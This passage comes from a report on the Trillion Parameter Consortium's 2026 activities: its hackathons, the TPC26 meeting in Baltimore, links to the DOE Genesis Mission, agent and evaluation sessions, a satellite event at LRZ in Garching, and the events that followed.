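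The remaining sessions were mostly about other work. Gagliardi was to present EuroTPC, and Stevens the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI programme. The second day included talks on weather models, software agents and the services research centres use to give scientists access to AI models. Argonne's preview, *Argonne researchers to highlight advances at joint supercomputing/high-performance computing conference in Japan*, also describes talks and updates and does not mention a TPC hackathon. The first quarterly hackathon apparently became a series of presentations, though members may have worked together informally between sessions.

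The SCA/HPCAsia 2026 organisers' *Event Report* (2026) confirms that the TPC event took place. The conference had 2,633 registrations in total, but there is no separate figure for the TPC event.

At least two more hackathons were scheduled for 2026. The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) planned one for members and invited guests at TPC26 in Baltimore, and Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Center (2026) announced another for the autumn. Teams at the centre would work with a mentor to build a first prototype of their own idea or make an existing AI application run faster. The centre's description does not mention the six initiatives, and its hackathon is closer to a training course than to the joint projects that TPC had planned in San Jose.

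Searches found no data set, model, software package or test suite that TPC has released under any of the six initiatives. The evaluation suite may have the best chance of appearing soon, because a working group on evaluation existed before TPC25 and building tests costs far less than training a model. The open model is the most ambitious initiative and remains an official goal. CORDIS describes TPC's aim as open language models that rival the largest private ones.

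Meanwhile, another group has started a large open training run, which Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced in September 2026. The foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing. The mixture-of-experts model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and is being trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the TPC founders' formula, the run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, one sixteenth of what they expected Aurora to deliver in a month. TPC's members have enough computers for a run of that size, but they would still have to agree on a design, prepare the data together and persuade at least one centre to set aside the time.

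## The 2026 all-hands meeting in Baltimore

The Trillion Parameter Consortium planned TPC26 for Baltimore, from Sunday 31 May to Wednesday 3 June 2026. Its May slides listed five plenary sessions, 40 breakout sessions with more than 150 short talks and informal discussions, seven optional tutorials, a small exhibition, a job fair, and hackathons for members and invited guests. The hackathons would run on Sunday and Monday, and the general conference would start on Monday.

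The format was similar to San Jose's, but with more sessions running at once. TPC25 had six breakout rooms, and TPC26 was to have eight parallel tracks. Argonne National Laboratory's timetable of its own staff's contributions lists breakouts in five time blocks from Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon. With eight tracks, that would make 40 sessions of about four talks each. On the conference site, the consortium gave the theme as collaboration between companies and public research institutions, and hoped to attract funding agencies and venture capitalists too. The slides, site and timetable all predate the conference, so they don't confirm that every planned session took place.

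The organisers expected 500 people, compared with the 350 who had come to San Jose. Argonne National Laboratory's preview of the meeting, *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026), gives only "several hundred". The figure of 800 that some summaries give for attendance is Argonne's count of active participants in the whole consortium. Searches found no final head count. If 500 people came, the eight tracks would have averaged about 60 people each, almost the same as in San Jose.

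In the same month that Argonne gave its figure of 800, the organisers counted 2,000 participants. Argonne did not define "active", but if it meant people who still take part, about three in five of the 2,000 no longer do.

### The Genesis Mission

Two of the main talks were to be about the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025. As Science|Business reported in *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*, the plan is to turn much of the government's network of databases and supercomputers into one AI platform for public and private researchers. The White House compared the mission to the Manhattan Project.

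Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission and was TPC26's main keynote speaker, with a talk titled "Reshaping Discovery: AI, the Genesis Mission, and a New Era for Science". Later that afternoon Stevens was to speak on "Agentic Science and the DOE Genesis Mission".

Stevens himself has a large part in the mission as director of ModCon, through which 17 of the department's laboratories develop AI models with companies and universities. ModCon's planned deliverables include pipelines that turn raw scientific data into training sets, a core framework for agents, and evaluation (Department of Energy, 2026). These resemble three of the six initiatives that TPC proposed after San Jose. Unlike ModCon, which is part of a government programme, TPC has to persuade its members to volunteer.

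Some of ModCon's work seems to have been on the Baltimore programme. One of its branches is called "Best Practices for Scientific Workflows", which was also the title of a contribution by Argonne's Robert Underwood. Kibaek Kim, also of Argonne, was to present a "GridAI Model Team" in a session that included talks on power grids. So TPC26 was partly a place for the American laboratories to show colleagues abroad what they were already building for their own government.

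In *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, Duraisamy (2026) recalls a private chat in February in which Stevens suggested that Genesis should be OpenClaw for science. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer with access to their files, messages and programs. A scientific version would presumably give researchers an agent that can use simulation codes, data sets and laboratory instruments. Catlett was to speak in Baltimore about gaps in OpenClaw and how to fill them.

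### Why agents matter to supercomputing centres

Agents were a major topic in Argonne's part of the programme, with "agent" or "agentic" in the titles of 11 of the 34 entries on its timetable. In the Tuesday morning talk "Scaling from Parameters to Processes", Foster was due to explain why agents matter for trillion-parameter models in particular.

TPC's founders had worried mainly about the computing needed to train a very large model. Agents add to the computing needed after training, because they run the model repeatedly as they make a plan, call tools, read the results and revise the plan. Running a model with N parameters takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, a third of what training takes. An agent that read and wrote a million tokens for one research task, using a trillion-parameter model, would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny amount for a supercomputer. But 20 million such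 tasks would need as much computing as the month-long training run that the founders imagined on Aurora. If 10,000 scientists each gave their agents ten tasks a day, they would reach that number in 200 days.

This estimate is rough because a mixture-of-experts model needs fewer operations per token, while computers usually run models less efficiently than they train them. It still shows why a centre that never trains a large model may need a lot of computing to run other people's. In slides for a research-computing meeting on 7 May, Foster (2026) joked that supercomputers used to belong to eccentric chemists tuning their Fortran code at two in the morning. Today's users, he wrote, arrive with "trillion-parameter models, venture capital" and the hope that the machine will also write the paper.

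Several breakout sessions were about the practical side of running AI models. Venkatram Vishwanath of Argonne was to lead two on how supercomputing centres can offer models and agents as a service. Such services could help with the access problem RIKEN had at the Kobe hackathon. Murali Emani was to present tests of how well mixture-of-experts models perform when run.

Federated learning was also a topic again, two years after the discussion in Sydney. Yijiang Li's talk was about training scientific foundation models across several supercomputers, which the session leaders in Sydney had considered difficult. A separate discussion was to cover how to keep each institution's data private during such training.

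Arvind Ramanathan led another discussion about "self-driving" laboratories, where software chooses and runs the experiments. Stevens and Foster had both included automated laboratories in the systems they described at TPC25.

### Testing models and keeping agents safe

Argonne staff were to lead or help lead two of the seven tutorials. Franck Cappello, Sandeep Madireddy, Neil Getty and Robert Underwood would teach good practice in testing how well models reason about science. This is harder than marking answers, because a model that has seen the question in its training data, or reached the right number through a faulty argument, may fail on the next problem. Cappello and Madireddy also planned two breakout sessions on evaluation, so the evaluation working group was among the busiest at the conference.

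Foster's tutorial, with a co-presenter, was about building and managing large systems of agents. It was to introduce Academy, Python software for running agents across different kinds of research computers. In a typical project, one agent might run next to an instrument while another is queued on a supercomputer hundreds of miles away. Software like Academy starts the agents, passes messages between them and detects when one has stopped, so each laboratory doesn't have to write its own tools for this.

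An agent's mistakes can do more harm when it has more access. Catlett was to lead a discussion on safety and alignment in agentic systems, and another Argonne researcher would argue that language models in science need new safety measures. On Wednesday Ramanathan planned a discussion of biosecurity. At the same time, his colleague Archit Vasan was to describe agents that help design drugs against intrinsically disordered proteins, which are hard to target because they have no fixed shape. The two subjects overlap because a system that is good at designing helpful proteins could also help somebody design a harmful one. The founders had recognised in 2023 that open release carries this kind of risk. Agents increase it because they can carry out steps that a user would otherwise need training to do.

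The last talks on Argonne's timetable, on Wednesday afternoon, returned to what scientists need from the largest models. Valerie Taylor was to discuss demands from materials science, Earth systems and cosmology, where a model has to respect constraints specific to the field. A climate model, for example, must not create water from nothing. Cappello was to speak about using AI to generate hypotheses.

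### A national mission and an international consortium

Stevens was to moderate a panel in Monday's opening session on how national and regional programmes could work together. Argonne's preview listed panellists from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and RIKEN. MCML's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium*, a notice from a machine-learning centre in Munich, names Gil, Katie Antypas of the National Science Foundation and Matsuoka, and adds a European panellist, Dieter Kranzlmüller, the head of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre.

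The subject was awkward for a conference with Gil as its main speaker. In the foreword to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026), he wrote that the mission's purpose is to safeguard America's energy, economic and national security, and that its success depends on the "broader American scientific community". But 29 of the 71 research organisations that TPC lists are in Europe, Asia or the Pacific.

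Analysts called for more global cooperation as soon as Trump announced the Genesis Mission. About six months later, around the time of TPC26, the trade publication HPCwire ran *Why International Cooperation Is Critical to Achieving Genesis Mission's Goals*. The economic argument for cooperation is the one TPC's founders made. Training data and tests are expensive to prepare, but a second country can then use them at almost no extra cost. Governments have less reason to share a leading model or time on their best computers, which they may regard as a national advantage. Countries should therefore find it easier to agree to work together on evaluation than to train a very large model together.

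On 4 June, the day after TPC26 was due to end, the Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries announced a $1 billion partnership on the goals of the Genesis Mission (FedScoop, 2026). American laboratories and Japanese research institutions had already formed working groups on some of the mission's challenges. The officials made the announcement in Washington, and there is no sign that TPC negotiated the partnership, though Monday's panel was to include people from both countries. The sum is several hundred times the budget of EuroTPC, but it went through an agreement between the two governments rather than through the consortium.

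Governments that spend so much will want to know what they get for it, which is difficult to measure. Participants at the department's university summit in February had discussed the aim of doubling research productivity. Duraisamy reported a worry there that Genesis might double output while destroying the conditions for the "1% of work that actually matters". The worry is reasonable, because if funders count papers, agents can double the number with fairly little effort, and reviewers will have twice as much to read. Funders could instead measure how long it takes to confirm a new material or drug candidate in the laboratory. That measure would be harder to manipulate, but it would miss discoveries whose value becomes clear only years later.

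Antypas and Matsuoka were also among the five keynote speakers, with Gil, Stevens and Noah A. Smith, vice provost for AI at the University of Washington. The organisers' site does not list their talk titles. A session on members' joint work, "Reports from the Field: TPC Collaborations", was on Wednesday at 12:30, with Ramanathan and speakers from industry and RIKEN. Argonne's notices do not name the projects the speakers would discuss.

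### The satellite event in Garching

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) planned a satellite event in Garching, near Munich, from 9:30 to 18:30 on Tuesday, 2 June, for people who could not travel to the United States. Monday's opening panel would begin at 14:00 in Baltimore, which is 20:00 in Germany, so the visitors would watch a recording of the opening session on Tuesday morning. They would then have lunch together and follow Tuesday's plenaries live in the afternoon. According to Argonne's timetable, Foster's talk would start at 14:30 in Garching.

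Streaming was to run in both directions between Baltimore and LRZ. MCML announced that a speaker at LRZ would give a keynote during the afternoon plenaries and that the centre would stream it to Baltimore. The closing session, at 22:00 German time on Wednesday, was too late for a German audience, so the organisers promised everyone a link to watch it afterwards. This is a cheap way to include people who lack the time or money for a transatlantic trip. But plenaries are the easiest part of a conference to follow remotely, and the plans did not include the breakout sessions, where working groups were to do most of their talking.

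### Events since Baltimore

After the workshop that ISC had scheduled in Hamburg for 26 June, the next event on the calendar was a hackathon at LRZ from 9 to 11 September 2026. LRZ offered 38 free places to applicants from universities and companies in any country. People with their own project could apply until 20 July to lead a team, and others could apply until 24 August to join one. Every project needed a licence, and LRZ preferred permissive open-source licences because they made it easier to find mentors.

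Including the events in Osaka and Baltimore, TPC had planned hackathons at three events in 2026, fewer than one a quarter. A search found no announcement of a 2027 all-hands meeting, but this may mean little, since Tabor Communications announced its role in TPC25 only four months before that conference opened.
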